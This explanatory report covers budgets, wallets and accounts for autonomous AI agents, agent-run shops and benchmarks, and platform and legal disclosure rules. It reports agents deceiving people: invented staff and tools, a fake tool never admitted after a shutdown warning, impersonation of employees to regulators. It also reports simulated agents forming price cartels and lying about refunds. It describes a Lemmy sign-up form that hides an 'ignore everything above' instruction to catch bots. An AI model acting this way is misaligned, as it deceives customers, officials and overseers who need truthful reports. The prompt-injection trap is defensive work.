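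Khan acknowledges that the 30 trials are nearly identical because the model ran at a temperature of 0. Better evidence comes from 160 runs at four temperatures, in which the library never exceeded the cap or refused a call it should have allowed. For a single agent, a four-line Python counter using the same estimates did just as well. The cap therefore holds because of reservation, and Rust mainly keeps programmers from forgetting the lock.

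Khan also compared the library with five existing setups. Three, built on the frameworks LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, limited the number of steps an agent could take. The other two tracked spending but checked it only after each call. All five exceeded a two-cent cap in every trial. In a related test, step limits let spending reach almost 14 times the cap, because some steps can cost far more than others.

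By default, the library reserves four to six times what calls actually cost, so it starts refusing them while money remains. In a trial with a five-cent cap, it completed 22 of 40 tasks and stopped with almost a fifth of the money unspent. More accurate estimates reduce this problem, but the most accurate method adds about one or two seconds to each call.

The library cannot cap some costs. Some models generate hidden reasoning before they answer, and providers charge for it even when it exceeds the maximum output length that the scaffold requested. The library also depends on accurate usage reports from the provider and works only within a single running program. Khan recommends using it as a first check, with the provider's own spending limit as a backstop.

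### What providers' limits do

An agent cannot tamper with a provider's spending limit unless it has access to the account settings, but these limits vary in how they work. OpenAI offers both alerts and hard limits. It sends an alert when spending reaches a set amount, but the agent keeps running. To stop the agent, the operator must set a monthly limit and turn on enforcement. According to OpenAI's *Spend limits*, the company rejects further requests once spending reaches that limit, though not instantly, so spending can slightly exceed it.

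OpenAI has changed this arrangement. Willison (2024), in *15th May 2024*, welcomed a new monthly cap for projects because OpenAI promised to reject any requests above it. Users later complained on OpenAI's forum that the cap no longer stopped requests. In *Project limits not being respected*, one user reports that OpenAI's support staff confirmed that project limits now only triggered notifications and that the documentation was wrong. An operator who had set a cap in 2024 and not checked it since could have lost the protection without knowing. Operators can test for this by setting a limit of about a dollar on a test project and seeing whether the calls stop.

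Anthropic's *Rate limits* lists monthly spending caps for each customer tier: $500 for Start, $1,000 for Build and $200,000 for Scale. Customers can set lower limits for the whole organisation or for a workspace (a subdivision of the account). However, a limit on the default workspace may not count or stop agents that Anthropic hosts, so the operator needs an organisation-wide limit to be sure of covering them.

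Google's *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* says that project caps take effect after about ten minutes and that users must pay for anything they spend in the meantime. Google Cloud suggests setting a cap slightly below the most one can afford. The agent in the earlier example spends $0.95 an hour, so the delay would cost about 16 cents. The delay matters far more in a runaway loop or after someone steals an API key. PPC Land's *Google finally adds Gemini API spend caps after billing chaos hit devs* mentions a developer who reported charges rising by $200 in 20 minutes. At that rate, the delay would cost $100.

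Most of these caps reset each month. Anthropic and OpenAI let traffic resume at the start of the next month, and Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* says that the blocked service comes back automatically. The example agent, on Anthropic's Start tier, would therefore run for 22 days, stop for about a week, and start again on the first of the month without anyone deciding that it should. A forgotten agent with a cap of $500 a month can spend $6,000 a year. Paperclip warns operators about this and tells them to pause an agent by hand if they don't want it to restart. It also offers a lifetime budget for a project, which suits an experiment with a planned end better than a monthly budget does.

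### Wallets and automatic payments

An agent that buys things needs a way to pay without asking its operator each time. One method is the x402 protocol, named after the web's status code 402, "Payment Required". A server answers a request with a price. The agent's software then signs a payment, usually in a cryptocurrency tied to the dollar, and repeats the request.

*Autonomous AI Agent*, a tutorial from the blockchain platform Avalanche, shows how to limit an agent's payments. The operator creates a second wallet for the agent and transfers money into it, $0.75 by default and $5 at most. The agent pays $0.02 each time it looks up a cryptocurrency price, and the software signs the payment without asking the operator to confirm it. The agent cannot access the operator's main wallet, so it cannot spend more than the balance of its own.

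A wallet's balance is a hard cap on an agent's total spending, and unlike a provider's monthly limit, it does not refill automatically. It doesn't limit individual payments, though, so an agent could spend the whole balance on one bad payment, as Lobstar Wilde did. The balance can also grow, because anyone who knows the wallet's address can send money to it, as traders did with Truth Terminal. If the operator wants the budget to stay small, someone has to move the surplus out.

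The tutorial uses a test network with play money, and its security would not be adequate for larger sums. It stores the private key to the agent's wallet in the browser, encrypted with the operator's wallet address. That address is public, so anyone who could read the browser's storage could probably recover the key and spend the agent's money.

### When the money runs out

An agent that runs out of spendable money can still look for a free alternative to what it wanted to buy, ask its operator for more money, or try to earn some. If it runs out of model usage, it cannot do anything, including tell anyone that it has stopped. Any reply it promised by Friday or series of posts it was halfway through publishing stays unfinished, and the people waiting get no explanation.

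The scaffold may also mistake a spending cap for a temporary rate limit, because Anthropic returns the same type of error when a customer reaches its tier's cap as when an agent sends requests too quickly. Waiting a few seconds resolves a rate limit, but after a spending cap every retry fails until the new month begins or the operator gets a higher limit. Anthropic includes a separate code that distinguishes the two, but the scaffold has to check for it. Limits on the number of steps can end a task just as abruptly. Khan quotes a maintainer of OpenAI's agent software as saying "We don't have anything amazing here right now" about what happens when an agent reaches its maximum number of turns.

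An agent's scaffold determines what it retains after a budget stop. Paperclip warns the operator at 80% of the budget and pauses the agent at 100%. The agent's tasks remain assigned to it, and it resumes them when the operator raises the budget or a new month begins. By then, its information may be weeks old, and someone else may have finished the job. In a scaffold like the Village's, an agent that is stopped suddenly could forget whatever it has done since it last updated its memory.

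A better arrangement has two thresholds: a hard cap, and a lower one at which the scaffold prompts the agent to finish or cancel what it has started, save its notes and inform anyone who is waiting. With a $500 cap and the spending rate of the earlier example, setting the lower threshold at 80% would leave more than four days for this, although an hour would usually be enough. A runaway loop might leave no time at all, so the operator still needs the hard cap.

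### Cheap actions

A spending cap limits the operator's losses but does little to protect the people an agent contacts, because the harm an action causes them barely depends on its price. At $0.095 a call, $500 pays for more than 5,000 calls, each of which could send an email. With Haiku 5.5, the same $500 would pay for more than 100,000 calls. An agent with a command line could send even more messages, since it can write a script in one call that sends thousands. A single message can do harm if it contains a false accusation or somebody's private data.

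Providers' limits on the number of requests don't help much either. Anthropic lets customers on its lowest standard tier send Sonnet 5.5 up to 4,000 requests a minute. That limit is meant to manage the load on Anthropic's computers, and it is far higher than one agent needs.

Limiting the harm an agent's actions can cause requires a budget for the actions themselves, such as five messages a week to people who have not written first. The tool that sends the messages should enforce the limit, and the agent should have no other way to send them. A polite question and a threat count equally toward the limit, so some operators also require a person to approve each message.

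## What agents have done when told to earn money

Some operators tell an agent to make money as well as spend it. An agent that covered its own costs could keep running indefinitely, and running a business gives it reasons to contact strangers. The best-documented attempts are shops set up by Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that tests how AI agents run real and simulated businesses. Most of its real businesses have struggled to make a profit.

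### Project Vend

In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had an agent nicknamed Claudius run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. *Project Vend*, Anthropic's report, describes the shop as a small refrigerator with some baskets on top and an iPad for checkout. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, almost all of them Anthropic employees. In its prompt, Claudius was told to generate profits and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0. Anthropic's follow-up that December, also titled *Project Vend*, covers a second phase with newer models and more tools.

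| | Phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Sonnet 4, then Sonnet 4.5 |
| Starting balance | A placeholder in the published prompt | No figure given |
| Tools | Web search, notes, Slack, control of prices, and an email tool that could not send real emails | Also a customer database, a display of what each item had cost, a web browser, payment links and reminders |
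| Other agents | None | A "CEO" and a designer of merchandise |
| Human help | Andon Labs restocked the shop for an hourly fee and played the wholesalers without telling the agent | People approved purchases, delivered and shelved goods, and sorted out trouble with customers |
| Result | Lost money | Few loss-making weeks by the end |

In phase one, Claudius missed easy profits. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, and Claudius said it would keep the request in mind. It quoted prices for tungsten cubes without checking what they cost. Its net worth fell most steeply when it bought a lot of metal cubes, which it went on to sell at a loss. Customers also talked it into discounts and free goods. One employee asked why it gave Anthropic staff 25% off when they made up 99% of its customers. Claudius conceded the point and announced an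 end to discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

Claudius also made false claims. For a time it told customers to pay into a Venmo account that did not exist. On 31 March it described a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee named Sarah. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service and claimed to have signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' address. On 1 April it promised to deliver goods itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When staff objected that it was a language model, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. Its notes then described a meeting with security that never happened, at which it supposedly learned that the episode was an April Fool's joke, and after this it returned to normal.

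Anthropic does not know what triggered this episode, but it acknowledges that the setup was somewhat deceptive, since Claudius was using Slack after being told it was using email. There is little reason to blame the profit goal, because claiming to own a blazer earned no money. Anthropic has a more plausible explanation for the discounts, which is that the model gave in to customers too readily because it had been trained to be helpful.

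The most useful change in phase two was requiring Claudius to check prices and delivery times with its research tools before quoting them. Its prices rose and its delivery estimates became longer, but both were more realistic.

The CEO agent, Seymour Cash, was much less useful. Anthropic introduced it to put pressure on Claudius through sales targets and a requirement that Cash approve all financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half. However, Cash approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled refunds and doubled store credits, which cost the shop the full price of an item instead of part of it. Cash also made arithmetic errors. In one message, it put the gap to its $15,000 revenue target at $12,287.25, while its own figures give $12,350.80. Some nights the two agents drifted into long exchanges about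 "eternal transcendence". Anthropic thinks the shop may have made money despite Cash, and notes that both agents ran on the same model and so shared many weaknesses.

The agents were still easy to mislead. They were ready to agree to buy onions the following January at a fixed price, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Claudius offered a member of staff $10 an hour to work as a security guard, well below California's minimum wage. Another employee claimed, without evidence, that a whole department had voted on a name for the CEO agent. Claudius eventually announced that a colleague called Mihir was the actual CEO, and the people running the project had to overrule it.

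It is hard to tell how much the agent itself improved, because Anthropic changed the model, prompts, tools and staffing at overlapping times. Its employees had also begun to tire of asking for discounts, which would have raised profits even if the agent had not improved. Anthropic let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* try the setups from both phases, and these new customers were a harder test. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that the newspaper's machine went bankrupt after the reporters manipulated it into giving away all its stock.

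Andon Labs had similar results elsewhere. By August 2025 it had seven vending machines in the offices of AI companies and related firms, apparently including Anthropic's. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) puts their combined sales at over $14,000. None had made a meaningful profit, although Andon Labs staff intervened regularly. One agent held a "Happy Hour" at which it sold everything for $1, including a Tesla Cybertruck. It also sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, then let him pay the $1,000 with that credit. When someone questioned the finances, the agent estimated that the goods it had promised would cost about $493,000, against $40 in revenue. It asked Andon Labs for guidance and cancelled the orders.

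### A shop and a café in 2026

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco that sells books, candles, games and snacks. Its manager is Luna, a Claude agent unrelated to the AI Village agent of the same name. According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), the founders gave Luna $100,000 and a corporate credit card, and signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month. The rent totals $270,000, far more than the agent's budget. The founders said they wanted to learn what an agent could and could not manage, and were not seeking retail profits.

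Luna found decorators online, gave them instructions by phone and paid them. It also ordered too many kinds of scented candle and scheduled too few staff for the weekend. bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's reporting, says that the shop had lost about $13,000 and that Luna estimated it would break even at about $500 a day. That estimate looks optimistic, because rent takes about $250 a day and the rest would have to cover stock and the wages of two full-time employees.

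In August, Luna, the AI store manager, dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna had forgotten the policy it wrote and someone had to remind it. A month later, Slashdot summarised an SFGate reporter's visit to the shop, which had no customers and was losing money fast.

Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm in mid-April, run by an agent called Mona that uses Google's Gemini. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that the café took 44,000 kronor, or about $4,659, in its first two weeks. That title is hard to reconcile with Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026), which reports in May that sales had passed $5,700 but less than $5,000 of the original budget was left. Mona spent some of the money on things the café couldn't use. In Andon Labs' account, quoted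 in Willison's *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (2026), Mona ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove. It suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, but staff warned that they would probably explode. It also bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh ones. The baristas displayed the oddest purchases to customers on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame".

### Charity fundraising and small experiments

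The AI Village had its agents raise money for charity in 2025 and again in 2026. The second attempt used more capable models but raised less, according to the project's account, "More capable AI, less money raised". Donations depend on how many people are watching and how novel they find the project, as well as on the models' capability. Sage's restrictions on unsolicited outreach may also have made it harder to raise money.

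Private operators have run much smaller experiments, which are known only from the operators' own reports. One agent spent $2,370 and earned $50 in 79 days. Another had $1,500 to run advertisements on Meta's platforms for a month. Advertising results depend heavily on the product, the price and the existing audience, so even a good month would be weak evidence of the agent's skill unless a person ran a similar campaign for comparison.

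Published cases are also a biased sample. An operator whose agent earns nothing may switch it off and never write about it. Operators who announce a success may be selling a course, a program or the agent itself. The large losses at Andon's shops are more believable because they don't flatter the company, although they still bring it attention.

### Publicity, human labour and skill

An agent's income can come from people's curiosity about it. Truth Terminal's fortune came largely from gifts, and Claudius's customers included employees who were trying to trick it. Barmann (2026) argues in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* that Andon Market has no clear purpose except to market Andon Labs, and admits that his own article adds to the publicity. Andon Labs could therefore benefit from the shop even while the shop loses money. The company could also misread a busy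 week, because a candle sold to someone who came after reading about Luna counts as an ordinary sale.

People also do much of the work. In phase two of Project Vend, tungsten cubes became easier to sell at a profit after Andon Labs bought a laser-etching machine and could engrave them itself. Anthropic doesn't mention the cost of model usage or of the engineers' time in either of its reports, so the shop may not have covered all its costs even in its profitable weeks.

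Fortune (2026) reports that the two employees at Andon Market formally work for Andon Labs, which guarantees their pay. If Luna cancels a shift, people at the company handle the worker's pay. This sensibly protects the employees, but it also means the agent does not bear the full consequences of managing them badly. Petersson, one of the founders, says the café has no human "decision-makers", although baristas make and serve the coffee.

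Outsiders can't easily check how many decisions the agents make alone. In Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name, the agent claims to make dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input, and to consult a human "Board" when it lacks a tool or is unsure about strategy. Someone had asked for logs that separated its decisions from people's, but the post instead gives examples reported by the agent itself, such as orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards.

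Simulations make it easier to measure an agent's own skill, since nobody restocks the shelves for it or visits out of curiosity. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a benchmark of the same name, in which an agent runs a simulated vending machine for a year and has to deal with hostile suppliers and late deliveries. Each model's score is its average over five runs. According to Futurism, Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into just over $8,000 on average, while Gemini 3 Pro reached almost $5,500. So these models can price goods, buy stock and negotiate well enough to make money under fixed rules. Real customers and landlords have been harder to deal with, though the real businesses also used different models and started with different amounts of money.

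### Whether pressure to earn changes conduct

In its 2025 safety report, Andon Labs says that practically every case of apparent deception by its vending machine agents involved an agent making something up to please a customer. Most of the false claims it found therefore did not come from pressure to earn money, though such pressure could plausibly lead an agent to mislead people or send more unwanted messages.

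An Andon Labs employee asked an agent running on OpenAI's small model gpt-oss-20b who made sure that its prices were fair. The agent described a pricing team and, when asked for names, invented four people. Its reasoning shows that it knew it had no real names and chose generic ones. The lie made the shop look better organised but had no obvious effect on sales. The profit goal might even have reduced such behaviour, since Andon Labs found that reminding agents of that goal helped them resist customers who were exploiting them.

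A GPT-5 agent falsely claimed to have a tool that filled an Amazon shopping cart for a person to approve. When Axel, an employee of Andon Labs, doubted this, the agent invented a name for the tool and a list of its inputs. Axel then warned that lying could lead to closer monitoring, a different model or permanent shutdown. The threat stopped the agent from adding further details, and it said it would stop using the tool unless he re-enabled it, but it never admitted that the tool did not exist. The threat cannot have caused the original lie, because the agent had already told it.

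Agents can also send unsolicited messages without an earning target. ALMA had no task and still contacted other agents on Twitter. In Andon's network, a customer who pretended to have $1 million asked a vending agent to find new language-processing algorithms, and the agent drafted an email to MIT about licensing some. A person reviewed the email and stopped it. The agent may have been trying to make a sale, but it was also doing what a customer had asked. At the Stockholm café, according to PYMNTS, Mona impersonated two employees in emails to city regulators. This deception was more serious because it targeted officials who had not agreed to take part in an experiment. Mona may have done it to get the business running, or just because writing as a person was easier.

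The strongest evidence that earning targets lead to misconduct comes from simulations. In the Vending-Bench simulation, the prompt tells the agent to do whatever it takes to maximise its bank balance. Several Claude models responded with tactics that would be dishonest or illegal in a real business. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview engaged in behaviour that included forming price cartels, lying about paying refunds and trying to control a competitor's prices. Of these tactics, Opus 4.8 used only price fixing, and less often.

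Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports a partial return to the earlier pattern. Claude Fable 5 falsely told a supplier that a competing distributor had offered a lower price. In a separate set of business simulations, it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. With so few runs, a gap that large would appear by chance about one time in ten even if the two models were equally likely to form cartels. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did. To check whether this explained the collusion, Andon Labs adjusted for the total number of emails and found that Fable 5's rate of emails about coordination was still more than twice as high.

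TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports Andon Labs' findings that Claude Opus 5 invented competitors' quotes, broke 11 truces with other agents and paid customers only $8.54 in refunds across six runs. It recognised that price-fixing could violate US competition law but later proposed similar arrangements.

Models responded differently to the same prompt. When GPT-5.5 competed against Opus 4.7, it quoted real prices to suppliers and refunded every customer, while Opus 4.7 invented quotes and paid no refunds. GPT-5.5 also made more money. It joined price cartels in that test but refused every invitation to join one in later runs against Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. Misconduct did not reliably help a model win, since Fable 5 finished behind both other models in those runs.

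These comparisons cannot show how much the earning target contributes, because every model had one. A proper test would run the same model many times in the same simulated shop, changing only the instructions. One version could ask the agent to maximise profit, another could ask it to serve customers well while covering costs, and a third could add a warning that the operator will shut the agent down if it loses money. Researchers could then count the false statements and unsolicited messages under each version.

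The agents would also need to believe the simulation is a real business, which is becoming harder to arrange. In one run, Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were "part of the simulation anyway". It might treat real customers better, or it might justify skipping payments in another way. In another run, it described price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" and then colluded with competitors, so knowing that nobody would be hurt does not fully explain what it did.

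## How agents get public accounts and whether they are labelled

An agent needs accounts before it can sell anything, publish code or write to a stranger. In most deployments a person opens them and gives the agent access. Some agents try to sign up on their own, which many websites forbid and try to prevent. Platform rules, and sometimes the law, determine whether an agent's account must be labelled.

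### Accounts that the operator opens

When an agent joins the AI Village, Sage gives it a Google Workspace account, which includes Gmail, and a GitHub account. Binksmith says that Sage also adds the agent to the Village's GitHub organisation, where all the agents store their projects. The organisation holds an access token for Cloudflare, a web infrastructure company, and the agents use it to put websites online. According to Binksmith, quoted in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”* (Willison, 2025), Sage gives agents such accounts to see how well they can do real tasks that require dealing with the outside world, such as running a merchandise store.

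Many websites let people sign in with a Google account instead of registering separately, and some of the agents have used theirs to join Twitter, Substack and the merchandise printer Printful. The agents opened these accounts themselves, but Sage had set up the Google login. Each account is therefore linked to a known organisation, even if a reader on Twitter cannot see which one.

An agent can also use its operator's accounts, as OpenClaw does when people connect it to their email. Recipients then see the name of a person who may not have read the message. An agent with this access may also open new accounts in the operator's name, as Jack Luo found when his agent made a dating profile for him. Giving the agent separate accounts avoids this confusion, but strangers still need to be told that an agent runs them.

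### An agent that had to find its own accounts

An agent called Tenner, which was not allowed to use its operator's identity, described what happened in an email to the security expert Bruce Schneier. Schneier published the full email on 2 September 2026 in *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*.

Tenner calls itself an autonomous instance of Claude. By its account, it received a rented server, a cryptocurrency wallet containing $4.75, a metered budget for model calls, and 24 hours to bring the wallet up to $10. Three rules barred it from using its operator's identity, from forging documents or defeating identity verification, and from claiming to be human if someone sincerely asked.

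Tenner says identity checks never blocked it in 20 hours, because something else always stopped it first. Captchas, the puzzles websites use to tell people from programs, kept it off Substack, four servers of the social network Mastodon and most servers of Lemmy, a network of discussion forums. GitHub refused its connection because it came from a data centre's address. Hacker News let it register but hid its posts from everyone else. The Lemmy server lemmy.world deleted a post because the account was less than seven days old, and Reddit's sign-up page needed more memory than Tenner's server had.

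Tenner also had trouble getting paid before its deadline. Stripe, PayPal, Gumroad, Upwork and Fiverr would all have taken about two days to pay out, which was too long. Tenner also tried a market that offers paid tasks to AI agents and does not check identities. The only task it could have finished in time offered a prize of $10.50 but required a stake of $13.27, which was far more than Tenner had.

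Tenner concludes that identity verification is not what really keeps agents off websites, but this is partly a result of Tenner's deadline. An agent that runs for months can wait a week for an account to mature or two days for a payment, and would then face the identity checks that Tenner never reached. Captchas and the distrust of data-centre addresses would obstruct it however long it had.

Tenner got a working email address without using anyone's identity, and the receiving servers accepted six of its seven messages. This supports Willison's point about the Village that even if Sage took away its agents' email accounts, they could still open a browser and register for free email elsewhere. An operator who closes an agent's account therefore can't assume that the agent has no others.

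### Traps in sign-up forms

Schneier also published an email from another self-described autonomous agent, which goes by its website's name, agentatwork. It had surveyed the sign-up forms of Lemmy servers. Many of these servers ask applicants to answer a question in writing, and they post the question publicly, so agentatwork could read the forms without applying. It contacted 497 servers. Of the 477 that responded, 257 required an application.

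Eight of the 257 forms (3.1%) contained an instruction aimed at bots. The form for lemmy.ml, the largest server, includes an instruction for bots to ignore everything above and give the answer to 24+24. A person would skip this, but a language model may obey it and reveal that it is a bot. This is prompt injection (hiding instructions for a model in text that it reads) used as a defence. On one form the instruction is invisible to people, and agentatwork withheld that server's name because publishing it would ruin the trap.

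The eight servers have 67,110 of the 530,509 users in the survey, or almost 13%. But lemmy.ml alone accounts for 58,455 of them, and the other seven together have fewer than 2% of all users, so the practice is rare outside one large server. agentatwork concedes that a script could check compliance with only three of the eight instructions, and that the method catches only naive models.

Schneier does not report checking either email. agentatwork says it published its tool and data, which would let other people repeat the survey. Anyone can read the lemmy.ml form. Tenner's evidence is mainly its own ledger.

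Some readers doubted that the senders were autonomous. One suggested that people pretending their odd behaviour comes from an autonomous model had become a genre of news story and cryptocurrency scam. Schneier replied "Possibly" and added that both emails read like AI writing. Their style is some evidence that a model wrote them, but it doesn't show who chose the projects or decided to contact Schneier. A person's help wouldn't change the survey's count of forms with traps, but it would make Tenner's account of what an agent can achieve alone much less informative.

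### What the platforms require

X, formerly Twitter, requires the operator of an automated account to turn on an "Automated" label, state in the profile that the account is a bot and who operates it, and link it to an account that a person manages. According to X's *About automated account labels*, turning on the label makes this link public. But operators have to turn on the label themselves, and a linked account under a pseudonym may not reveal much about its owner.

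X still restricts what a labelled bot can do. Its *Automation rules*, updated in April 2026, allow automated posts for information, entertainment or novelty. They prohibit automated likes, and permit automated replies and mentions only to users who have indicated that they want them. An AI reply bot also needs prior written approval from X. X's developer documentation lists "AI-generated content" as well as replies under the heading for uses that require approval, so it is unclear whether an agent that only posts its own essays needs permission.

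Both sets of rules also prohibit automating X's website instead of using its official programming interface, and accounts that do so can be permanently suspended. An agent that posts by clicking through the website, as the Village's agents ordinarily do, would seem to break this rule even if its profile is clearly labelled. ALMA, which contacted other agents on Twitter, might also break X's rule on unsolicited mentions, which makes no exception when the recipient is a bot.

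X has tightened enforcement during 2026. PiunikaWeb's *X API blocks automated spam replies* (2026) reports that since February X's programming interface has rejected automated replies unless the original poster mentioned or quoted the replying account. In July, X removed 42,000 chatbot accounts. The News International's *X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts, wins praise from users* (2026) quotes Nikita Bier, X's head of product, saying that using AI to engage with users "without a human in the loop runs counter to our mission". His position is stricter than X's written rules, which allow X to approve such bots.

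X has since started asking suspected bots to prove that a person manages them. The user has to submit a selfie video or use Face ID or Touch ID (Hutchinson, 2026, *X adds liveness check to counter bots*). This can show that a person has access to the account, but not that the person writes or reads its posts. In November, X was also testing a way to detect and tag AI-generated posts automatically (Hutchinson, 2026, *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels*). If this works, readers will no longer have to depend on operators to label their own bots, but the tags still won't tell them who the operator is.

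GitHub's terms instead require a human to create the account and make that person responsible for whatever happens on it. ConductAtlas' *Provision record*, which tracks changes to companies' terms, confirms that the May 2026 version still bans accounts registered by bots. GitHub does permit machine accounts, which are only for automated tasks. Under a 2024 version of its terms, an individual must set up the machine account, accept the terms on its behalf, provide a valid email address and take responsibility for its actions.

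A GitHub machine account can therefore be legitimate without showing other users who is behind it. The definition does not require a label or a public name, and the same version of the terms made real names optional for most free accounts. By July 2026, according to ConductAtlas, each user could have only one free machine account besides a personal one. That is enough for a hobbyist with one agent, but an organisation with more than 15 agents, such as Sage, would have to pay for some of the accounts or have several people take responsibility for them.

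Wikipedia has long allowed bots, but its volunteers must approve each one for a particular task. The bot needs its own account, which identifies it as a bot and names its operator. Task-by-task approval suits a program that fixes broken links better than an agent that chooses its own projects. Wikipedia's policy of 20 March 2026, quoted in Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the 'I'm Being Censored' Playbook After Getting Banned*, also prohibits anyone from using language models to generate or rewrite article content, except to copyedit their own text or help with translation.

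Labelling an agent's article cannot make it acceptable under that policy. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* describes an agent that wrote entries on subjects including Constitutional AI, a method of training models. After editors banned it, the agent complained on its blog that its edits had cited verifiable sources. Even if they had, that would not have answered the editors' objection, because the policy covers how text is produced as well as whether it is accurate.

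Bluesky, a social network similar to X, also allows bots. Under its developer guidance, a bot should like, repost or reply to a user's posts only if that user has tagged it. This protects people from unwanted contact but doesn't show them who runs the account.

### What disclosure laws add

A platform can do little to an operator beyond closing an account. The law can impose penalties, but many of the posts an unsupervised agent is likely to write fall outside the main disclosure laws in Europe and California.

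Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, and three of its duties matter for agents:

- The provider of a system that interacts directly with people must design it to tell them that it is an AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person.
- The provider of a system that generates text must mark the output in a form that machines can detect, as far as this is technically feasible.
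- The deployer, meaning the person or organisation using the system, must disclose that a text is AI-generated if it is published to inform the public on matters of public interest.

Amendments that entered into force in July 2026 kept this date for most of Article 50. For systems already on the market, they gave providers until 2 December 2026 to add the machine-readable marks. Only software can detect these marks, so they will not help an ordinary reader who sees a post on a website.

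It is not always clear who the provider is. The Act defines a provider as whoever develops an AI system and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. For an OpenClaw agent, that could be the company behind the model, OpenClaw's maintainers, or the operator who combined the two and gave the result a name. Releasing software as open source does not exempt its developers from Article 50.

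The duty to disclose that published text is AI-generated does not apply if the text has both gone through human review or editorial control and been published under the editorial responsibility of a person or organisation. An operator who reads and approves every post could rely on this exception. An operator who accepts responsibility for an agent's blog but reads the posts only after they are published probably could not.

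For example, ALMA's reply to Jeff Geerling, an essay about AI's effect on open-source software, arguably informs the public on a matter of public interest. By the developer's account nobody reviewed it, so the exception would not apply if ALMA published it now. The developer still might not have to label it, because the Act does not place deployers' duties on individuals who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes. A company or a non-profit such as Sage could not use this exclusion. Hobbyists run many of the unsupervised agents, so the exclusion removes a good part of the law's effect.

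California's bot disclosure law, in force since July 2019, is narrower. It prohibits using a bot to communicate online with a person in California only if the user intends to mislead that person about the bot's artificial identity. The user must also aim to deceive the person about the content of the message in order to encourage a commercial transaction or influence a vote. A user who clearly and conspicuously discloses that the account is a bot is not liable under this law.

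These terms fit an unsupervised agent badly. The law depends on what a person intended, and an operator who never told an agent to pose as human may not have intended to mislead anyone. The law also covers bots on public websites and apps, so it is doubtful whether a private email counts. If Mona, the Stockholm café agent, had impersonated employees to regulators in California, the law would probably not have applied, because Mona's emails were not meant to sell anything or influence an election.

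| What an unsupervised agent sends | EU, Article 50 | California |
|---|---|---|
| An essay on AI policy, from a hobbyist's agent | Probably no duty on the operator to label it | No, since it involves no sale or vote |
| The same essay, from a company's agent | The operator must disclose that AI wrote it | No, for the same reason |
| A thank-you email to a stranger | The provider must design the system to say that it is an AI, unless this is obvious | No |
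| A public sales pitch by an agent posing as a customer | The same design duty if the agent interacts directly with people | Yes, if the operator intended the deception |

Disclosure under Article 50 and the California law means revealing that a machine is involved. Neither requires the message to name the operator, and liability for its content is a separate legal question.

### Labels that point to the wrong party

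People can know that an AI wrote a message and still be wrong about who sent it. The AI Village's Christmas emails came from addresses named after models, such as claude-opus-4.5@agentvillage.org, and the one to Rob Pike was signed "Claude Opus 4.5". Willison saw comments from people outraged that Anthropic would email strangers, although Anthropic had made the model but had nothing to do with the experiment.

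The email included the project's name and web address under the signature and disclosed at the bottom that Pike was interacting with an AI system. But a model's name looks like a sender's name, and far more people have heard of Claude than of Sage. Tenner's email has the same weakness because it describes its author as a Claude instance and does not name the operator. A signature such as "an AI agent run by Sage, using Anthropic's Claude" would distinguish the operator from the model in one line.

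### Whether the rules reward concealment

Tenner argues that websites give agents a reason to hide what they are. It says it declared itself an AI in the first line of everything it posted, yet websites blocked it just as they would have blocked a bot that said nothing. It also says that bots have no way to ask for a label. Tenner presents this declaration as one of its three rules, but the rule it lists only forbids claiming to be human when someone sincerely asks.

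Another agent's experience supports part of this argument. In *What Happened When mastodon.social Suspended My AI Agent Account*, Andy says that it had turned on Mastodon's bot flag and was hiding nothing, but mastodon.social suspended it anyway, saying that the server does not host generative AI accounts. As part of the evidence, the moderators cited a post in which Andy openly explained that it had memory files and an operator. This account, too, comes from the agent itself.

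But Andy's case also contradicts Tenner's claim that no channel exists. Andy still had accounts on seven other Mastodon servers, and most of them accepted it. X has its label, GitHub has machine accounts, and Wikipedia has approved bots. These three expect a person to take responsibility for the account, which Tenner's operator had ruled out by forbidding it to borrow a human identity. Tenner lacked a channel for an agent that nobody would vouch for, and platforms have understandable reasons not to provide one.

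Labelling an agent doesn't make its unwanted messages any less unwanted. In a March 2026 exchange copied by Elektrine (2026), a user of the network that includes Mastodon says that agents labelled "automated" nearly always still behave like spammers. Another user distinguishes deliberate spammers from people who mean no harm but whose agents "are spontaneously interacting inappropriately". These are impressions rather than counts, but they fit the case of Pike, who was furious about an email clearly identified as coming from an AI.

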